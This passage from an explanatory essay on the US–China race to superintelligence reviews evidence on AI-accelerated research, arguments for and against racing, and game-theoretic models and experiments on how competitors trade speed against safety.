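Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another form of the same measure, equal to e^*L* if the logarithm is natural. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's results even though they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He wanted developers to have a common measure for setting safety standards.

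OpenAI tested 13 models on the same unseen sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

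Capabilities did not necessarily advance seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was much more capable. Similarly, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Loss does not reflect this stage, a point also made in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own figures.

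*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives another, less dramatic explanation for the change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the company's March 2026 model in similar terms. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog of research. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may result from OpenAI's method of measurement, and the company admits that its sample was small.

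The other set of data came from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal results, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included.

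In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require of researchers. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and the runs kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not change, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

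These results weaken Arbel and Tokson's argument from diminishing returns, at least for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less certain that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain from extra labour. The shortage could still slow progress later, as AI researchers think of more experiments than the company has chips to run.

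The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives a sceptical account of the Anthropic data in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic's models made the same one-time jump later, in which case AI assistance explains less of the jump than METR thinks. METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included other developers fits this explanation. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it also thinks knowledge leaks easily.

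Even a real acceleration would not make a lead longer in months. Two countries might be on the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable but still six months ahead. Arbel and Tokson are therefore too quick to say that the follower would catch up once it entered the cycle. It would also have to improve faster than the leader or copy from it. Supporters of racing have to show that the leader could use its 64-fold advantage within six months.

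### Will China race regardless?

Amodei made a strong case for the third premise to ChinaTalk. He argued that two hostile powers with no government above them each see great economic and military value in AI, so it is rational for both to keep developing it. As he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest in American overtures about safety. He agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, calling that argument "absolutely correct", but he thought truly convincing evidence of danger might change both governments' behaviour.

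China's published plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says the story that China is sprinting to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American sources. According to a criticism that Mateusz reports, the American commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI. Critics also argue that talk of a race could cause one.

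The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for those who assume a determined rival, because it shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a programme that then continues for other reasons. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up a large-scale weapons programme in 1942. Allied investigators found convincing evidence of this in late 1944, and the American project continued.

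The word "regardless" is also hard to reconcile with the evidence of copying. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, they will progress more slowly when American developers slow down. A six-month American pause would cut a seven-month lead to one month if Chinese developers kept their normal pace, but only to four months if they progressed at half that pace without new American models to learn from. People who attribute China's progress mainly to distillation should therefore expect a pause to shrink the American lead by less than it would if Chinese developers worked independently.

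### Sabotage and preventive attack

The United States has better models and far more computing power than China, so it would start a race as the favourite. But the fourth premise also requires China to let itself lose without interfering. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that no great power would do so. A state that saw a rival close to dominance could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argues that each side's ability to sabotage the other can deter both from trying to win outright.

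The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see. Here a state would have to act before the rival's project succeeded, at a point that nobody has defined. METR's team had 11 weeks, internal data and Anthropic's cooperation, and still could say only that the company's progress had accelerated by between 10% and 190%. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside, and could miss a breakthrough or prompt an attack over a false alarm.

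Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer could similarly recover from sabotage if it kept copies of its models in several places. Bombing would do more damage, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a visible intelligence explosion might lead a government to take a similar risk. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin.

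A threat of sabotage could deter a country from openly seeking dominance but still leave the world unsafe. It would also give developers a reason to hide their progress, which would make rivals more likely to miss real breakthroughs and to raise false alarms.

### Losing, accidents and time for safety

The fifth premise compares losing with a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of winning, a 55% chance of losing and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't race, and chances of 50%, 35% and 15% if it does. If winning is worth 100 points, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*X*, the expected value is 40 − 0.05*X* without racing and 50 − 0.15*X* with it, so racing is better only if *X* is below 100. Someone who thinks defeat would mean permanent tyranny might put *X* near zero, while someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction, and that a defeated country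 could one day recover, would put it far above 100.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials will accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems unbearable, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Supporters of racing reasonably reply that losing the race does not remove the risk, since everyone would face the dangers of a careless Chinese project if it won. Amodei made this point about a close contest, in which the United States would have to fear both Chinese dominance and unsafe Chinese AI. The reply is strongest if the American project would be much safer than the Chinese one, and weaker if racing makes the American project careless.

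Amodei's proposed way out in early 2025 was to treat the lead as a budget. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be a year and a half ahead. Export controls would enlarge the budget. Aschenbrenner had made a similar suggestion in 2024, that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. (Mathematical models give less straightforward answers about whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful.)

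Current estimates of the lead leave less time for safety work. Six months of it would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. If the United States used a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example, it would have less than two months for the work. It would also need to know the size of its lead quite accurately, and it could easily be wrong by three months.

No single company can use the national lead to slow down on its own, either. Anthropic may be months ahead of Chinese developers, but OpenAI and Google are much closer behind, and a company that stopped for six months would mainly lose its place to them. Amodei recognised that American companies have an advantage in coordinating, because one law can bind them all. The argument for using the lead to slow down therefore depends on regulation or an agreement between developers, so it cannot also be a reason to avoid both.

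Rendall and colleagues doubt that a leading government would use its lead to be more careful. They write that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would value safety, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lead lets a government be careful but doesn't give it a motive to be, and officials who regard any loss of ground as defeat will keep finding reasons to save the lead for later.

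### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. In Mateusz's summary, those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If both are true, rivals also understand it and have a reason to attack before they lose. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower might also be too strong for its makers to control. If they did control it, the few people in charge might no longer need the consent of voters, soldiers or courts, which would end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

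Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a country that starts a race may be overtaken, cause a war, or lose control of AI along with everyone else. The country that is ahead can easily forget that it might be overtaken. If China is not yet sprinting towards superintelligence, an American sprint could persuade it to start, and the United States might then lose a race that would not otherwise have happened.

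The case for racing still fails if the first assumption is wrong and no decisive advantage is within reach. According to Mateusz, if both sides raced for one anyway, they could end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons, less trust and neither able to impose its will. Even if an American lead were large enough to win a war, the losses might be unacceptable.

Supporters of racing can still dispute the conclusion. States are not perfectly rational, and a rival that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it. A country could then win quietly, although public promises to achieve global dominance make this harder. Supporters can also argue that stronger AI need not be harder to control if earlier models help align later ones. The acceleration of 2026 weakens this argument because it leaves less time to check each model before it helps build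 the next.

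## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both thought that a country with a large enough lead could give up part of it to improve safety. Whether a leader would do so depends partly on how its rivals would respond, and researchers have built mathematical models to work this out. In most of these models, each competitor weighs speed against the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The modellers choose most of the numbers for illustration, so the results are not forecasts. The models are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and for finding the assumption it depends on.

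### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

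Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, and a government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

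(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster | Expected value for the leader | Expected value for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
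| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The leader wins in every row and gives up safety only to keep the follower from overtaking it. Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. This partly supports the idea that a lead gives the leader room to be careful, but a bitter rivalry can remove most of that room. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ, so the model cannot be used to work out how careful the United States can be without being overtaken.

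The model also treats enmity as fixed, although governments can change it. If hostile speeches and export bans raised enmity from 0.25 to 1, the risk in the table would rise from 20% to 80% without any change in technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Information and the number of teams

More information can make this race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them.

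A team that knows nothing can still work out what a small cut in safety would bring. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Similar reasoning gives formulas for the other two cases, which produce the following probabilities of disaster:

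| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones realise that cutting corners is their best chance of winning, and a weak team that does so wins if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading accurate information does harm. If they are right, OpenAI's publication of its pretraining results could do harm as well as good,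 since it helps close rivals see how close they are.

Extra teams usually increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the best team and the second-best. With *μ* at 2, the leader's average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because all five are very unlikely to be weak.

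The warning about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, luck matters too. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first one wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

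In a less decisive race, a state gains less by cutting corners, so both states tend to behave more carefully. Lower decisiveness can also reverse the effect of information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because the larger effect is that states with very different capabilities learn of the gap and compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when nobody is sure which approach will work. The next frontier model probably fits the first description, whereas superintelligence may fit the second.

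Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate the dangers of secrecy and openness. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with 40 American ones. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that was only four months behind. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and other causes could explain both.

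They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, because a developer in second place still trains and releases powerful models. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state benefits from the other's care, while its own care lowers its chance of winning, so both become less careful. With enmity again at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, if neither state knows its own or the other's capability and the better performer always wins, each state's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

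### Developers that copy whatever succeeds

In the models so far, teams work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy those who do well. The players compete in pairs for a large final prize and earn a smaller income in each round. Some always follow safety precautions, others never do, and a third type starts safely and then copies its opponent's previous move. Unsafe players develop *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed, not safety), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

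If the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round, the income hardly matters. Suppose *s* is 1.5, *p* is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 points for each round a safe player needs to finish. Two safe players share the prize and get 50 points each per round. An unsafe player facing a safe one finishes in two thirds the time, which raises the prize's value per round to 150, but the risk of a setback halves this to 75 on average. Two unsafe players share the 150 and face the same risk, so each gets 37.5 on average.

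| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is *p* instead of 50%, universal safety is better for the players than universal risk-taking when 50 > 75(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above one third. The general condition is *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

In a population with equal numbers of safe and unsafe players, safe players get 50 or 0 depending on whom they meet, and unsafe players get 150(1 − *p*) or 75(1 − *p*). Players are more likely to copy safe behaviour if the sum of the safe payoffs, 50, is more than the sum of the unsafe payoffs, 225(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 78%. The general condition is *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

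With a speed gain of 1.5, risks between 33% and 78% fall in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where safety is better for all the players but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 78%, the risk makes players careful without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and gives the players a higher average payoff, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would do more harm than good.

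The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a risk of 67%, being unsafe is the better reply whatever the other player does, as in the table. From there to 78%, the game is a stag hunt. At a risk of 70%, for example, an unsafe player gets 45 against a safe opponent but would get 50 by being safe too. A group that was already safe would have good reason to stay safe, but a mixed group would probably drift towards unsafe behaviour. Assurances between developers could therefore be enough in the upper part of the zone, while rules or penalties are needed in the lower part.

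With more developers, it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize from the rest. Han and colleagues find that as the group grows, the dilemma zone expands upwards until the zone in which developers are voluntarily careful disappears.

If the prize is distant, the income from each round and the chance of getting caught matter more. Safe behaviour then tends to spread, because players who copy an unsafe opponent take away its advantage. An unsafe player who is caught loses only that round's income, which is a serious penalty in a long race. The penalty is trivial in the short race that Han and colleagues use as their main example, where the prize is worth 100 per round and the players divide an income of only 4. A regulator who expects a developer to reach a decisive breakthrough soon would have to put the prize itself at risk, for instance by banning the sale of a model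 built unsafely.

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. This is why unsafe development can be socially preferable in their model when the risk is below 33%. The bounds for a short race stay the same in a version where the racers share the damage from a setback. But if a 30% risk applied to millions of people who had no chance of winning the prize, the case against regulation would no longer hold. Counting their losses would make universal safety preferable at much lower levels of risk, extending the dilemma zone downwards.

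### When safety advances tempt competitors into more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always helps if precautions slow development less. If each unit of safety reduced speed by half as much, the leader could choose a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, twice as high as before. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the risk would fall from 80% to 60%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait before using a technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level after each round. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or do nothing. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Waiting is safer because a state may learn more before it acts, but its rival may act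 first.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1. Both states immediately use the most powerful version they have if doing so carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, both wait, and they use a weaker version, with a 5% risk, only if the follower catches up.

Suppose safety researchers lower the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, while the other values in the example stay the same (a 25% chance of learning more after each round, and a failure rate of 50% for a level 1 version and 5% for a level 2 version). The probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because states that would have waited now use the safer technology. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. Even if the researchers got the risk down to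 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the probability of disaster would be slightly higher than when both states waited.

The result requires that states can choose the riskier version and would have held back without the safety advance. If they already use the most dangerous version, making it safer can only help. This is probably true of most alignment research on models that developers will release anyway. The result is more relevant to systems that a developer or government is keeping back because it considers them too dangerous. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is higher, because bitter rivals already hold back less.

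Stafford and colleagues also question whether a larger lead makes a race safer. If enmity is moderate, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. But a fairly capable follower with strong enmity toward the leader may gamble on an unsafe version of the technology, which can push the leader to take more risk too. In that case, the danger falls when the follower catches up, because it no longer has to neglect safety to have a chance of winning.

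A U.S. lead over China could therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how bad the Chinese government thinks losing would be. A follower seven months behind may well be close enough to gamble. Export controls that widen the gap could make the follower give up or make it desperate, and nobody has the measure of enmity needed to predict which from the model.

### Companies that share a catastrophe

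A company may race to build AGI even if it expects winning to leave it worse off than if nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Suppose a firm values being first to AGI at 10 points and a catastrophe at −100, and whichever firm builds it first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −20, so the firm joins the race.

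UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that these companies may sincerely want regulation, because rules that applied to everyone would reduce the pressure to keep up.

The argument works only if a catastrophe harms bystanders as much as the firm that causes it. If it harmed only that firm, staying out would be worth 0, and no firm would compete for a prize worth −12. The firm must also believe that its entry hardly changes what the others do, but this is doubtful even within the model, because each additional firm leads the others to put more of their resources into speed.

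Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which racing is self-defeating in this way. Below it, firms can still expect to benefit from AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a market with few firms, more computing power can reduce the risk because the firms use some of it for safety, so limiting computing power there could increase the risk. Dziuda recommends considering fewer competitors combined with more support for each, which would be hard to reconcile with competition law.

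Polborn modelled a technology race in an earlier paper (2025). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) groups that paper with the work of Stafford and Emery-Xu as an analysis of how strategic competition can encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release AI too early because they want a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Without a large reward for being first, firms may enter the market too slowly.

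### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons companies go faster than they would under a common rule. One is the contest for commercial leadership. The other is that each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates, which economists call an externality.

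The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative. Under a rule that set one pace for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

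If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The contest accounts for less of the difference if the externality is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. In a version of the scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%. These shares also depend on the strength of the contest, which Gan set so that racing companies would put half their computing power into improving capabilities. The finding that the contest matters a lot therefore partly reflects the assumption that companies race that hard.

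The common rule would also be very strict. By Gan's formula, a period of 69 months corresponds to using about 0.06% of computing power for capability research instead of 50%. Progress would start about a thirtieth as fast as in the race and pick up later because total computing power doubles every six months. Milder limits would delay the schedule much less. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% would lengthen the 18 months to only about 22.

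In this model, devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk less than slowing down does. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Gan similarly expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. The estimated benefit of devoting more computing power to safety depends on the model's assumption that half of all learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half doubles only when the computing power devoted to it quadruples. If safety research were more productive than that, the gap between the two approaches would be smaller.

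One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company that can make a binding commitment to go slower, since they expect competitors to slow down too. The two results can both hold if competitors do slow down, but only partially. Gan adds that competitors' response depends on how the market divides the prize, and that they may not slow down at all.

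Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately. None of them could get ahead, and because each company's research would also advance every rival's AI, each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Armstrong and colleagues' model appears to give the opposite result, since two teams with equal and publicly known capability take no precautions at all. But teams in that model can still win by skimping on safety, whereas no company in Gan's can keep any gain to itself. Real publication is slower and less complete, and a company might publish enough to let its rivals catch up while withholding the results that would put it ahead.

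Secrecy causes a different problem in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which Gan summarises. Two firms choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that counts as safe gradually rises. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. So information that might make two close rivals more reckless in a single contest could help them show restraint over many rounds.

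### Regulation, liability and sharing the prize

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the regulators, courts and contracts that real companies have to deal with. Adding them to the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 changes the result considerably.

If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.6, the follower could not undercut the leader by going lower. The leader could then use its whole advantage for extra safety, choosing a level just below 0.8 and still winning. The risk of disaster would be about 20% instead of 80%. But this works only if the regulator can measure safety and has authority over every competitor.

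Liability makes a disaster worse for the team that causes it. If that team had to pay a penalty as large as the prize, the follower would gain nothing from overtaking at a safety level of 0.5, where success and disaster are equally likely. The leader could therefore choose 0.7, which would lower the risk of disaster to 30%. For the worst disasters, liability is less reliable than a minimum safety standard, because a company that is bankrupt or no longer exists cannot be made to pay.

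The teams could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a promise by AI companies to do this. If the winner in the example gave the loser a quarter of the prize, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Its expected gain would also rise, from 0.2 to 0.225, because the higher chance of success would outweigh the smaller share. With an equal split, both teams could be completely safe and would get 0.5 each. A selfish leader should therefore be willing to make the promise, provided that someone can enforce it after the leader has built the most powerful technology in the world.

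Sharing works less well between states that seek military supremacy, and they have no common court to enforce a promise to share. RAND has modelled the choice of whether to accelerate AGI as a trade-off between first-mover advantages and shared dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. RAND acknowledges that the model is incomplete but suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

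A minimum safety standard between states would need inspections. If the race is close and decisive, inspectors should ideally confirm that each side meets the standard without revealing how capable its systems are, because two states have the strongest reason to do no more than the standard requires when they learn that they are equally capable.

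## Experiments on how people and AI models behave in a race

Mathematical models rely on assumptions about how competitors choose. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and language models choose between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the one with people, using a two-player game based on Han's earlier evolutionary model.

### A race for two pounds

Each participant plays a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. A race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so races average nine rounds and players don't know which round will be the last. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2.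 Tied players get 50 points each.

Players also earn a few points per round, and Unsafe always earns more:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The risk is the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

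Suppose a player chooses Unsafe six times in nine rounds under a 60% cap. The player moves 6 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 12 steps and has a 60% × 6/9 = 40% risk of a setback. A rival who always chooses Safe moves nine steps, so the player wins and keeps about 70 points on average. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each.

The player could have done even better with a single Unsafe move, which is enough to win by half a step. The risk would be about 7%, and average earnings would be 103 points. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they keep only 27 points each on average. Over nine rounds, players earn more if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe, as long as the cap is above about 13%.

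### How the players chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, between June 2024 and July 2025. About a quarter dropped out or failed a test of the rules, and 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They estimate how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe move, holding the others constant.

Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. They expected players to be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. These attitudes predicted almost nothing, as in many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

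The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Players under the cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But they also played later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference is not significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality.

The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after the planned ones failed. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

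| Factor | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was Unsafe | 83% higher | *p* = 0.002 in the fullest regression; 0.057 in the preregistered one |
| The player is one step further ahead | 26% lower | *p* = 0.048 in one full regression; 0.113 in the other |
| The player's first move was Unsafe | 24% higher | Significant only before adding the other factors |

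Copying the rival is the best supported of the three effects. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after seeing the rival do so. Even this effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which accounts for some pairs being generally more reckless than others.

The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* refers to the effect of position, for which the evidence is much weaker. The two full regressions differ only in whether they account for the player's first move, and only one gives a significant result. The estimate also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead is instead associated with more Unsafe moves. This may be partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so reckless players are often leaders. The researchers warn that the regressions show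 associations, not causes, and most of the variation from round to round remains unexplained.

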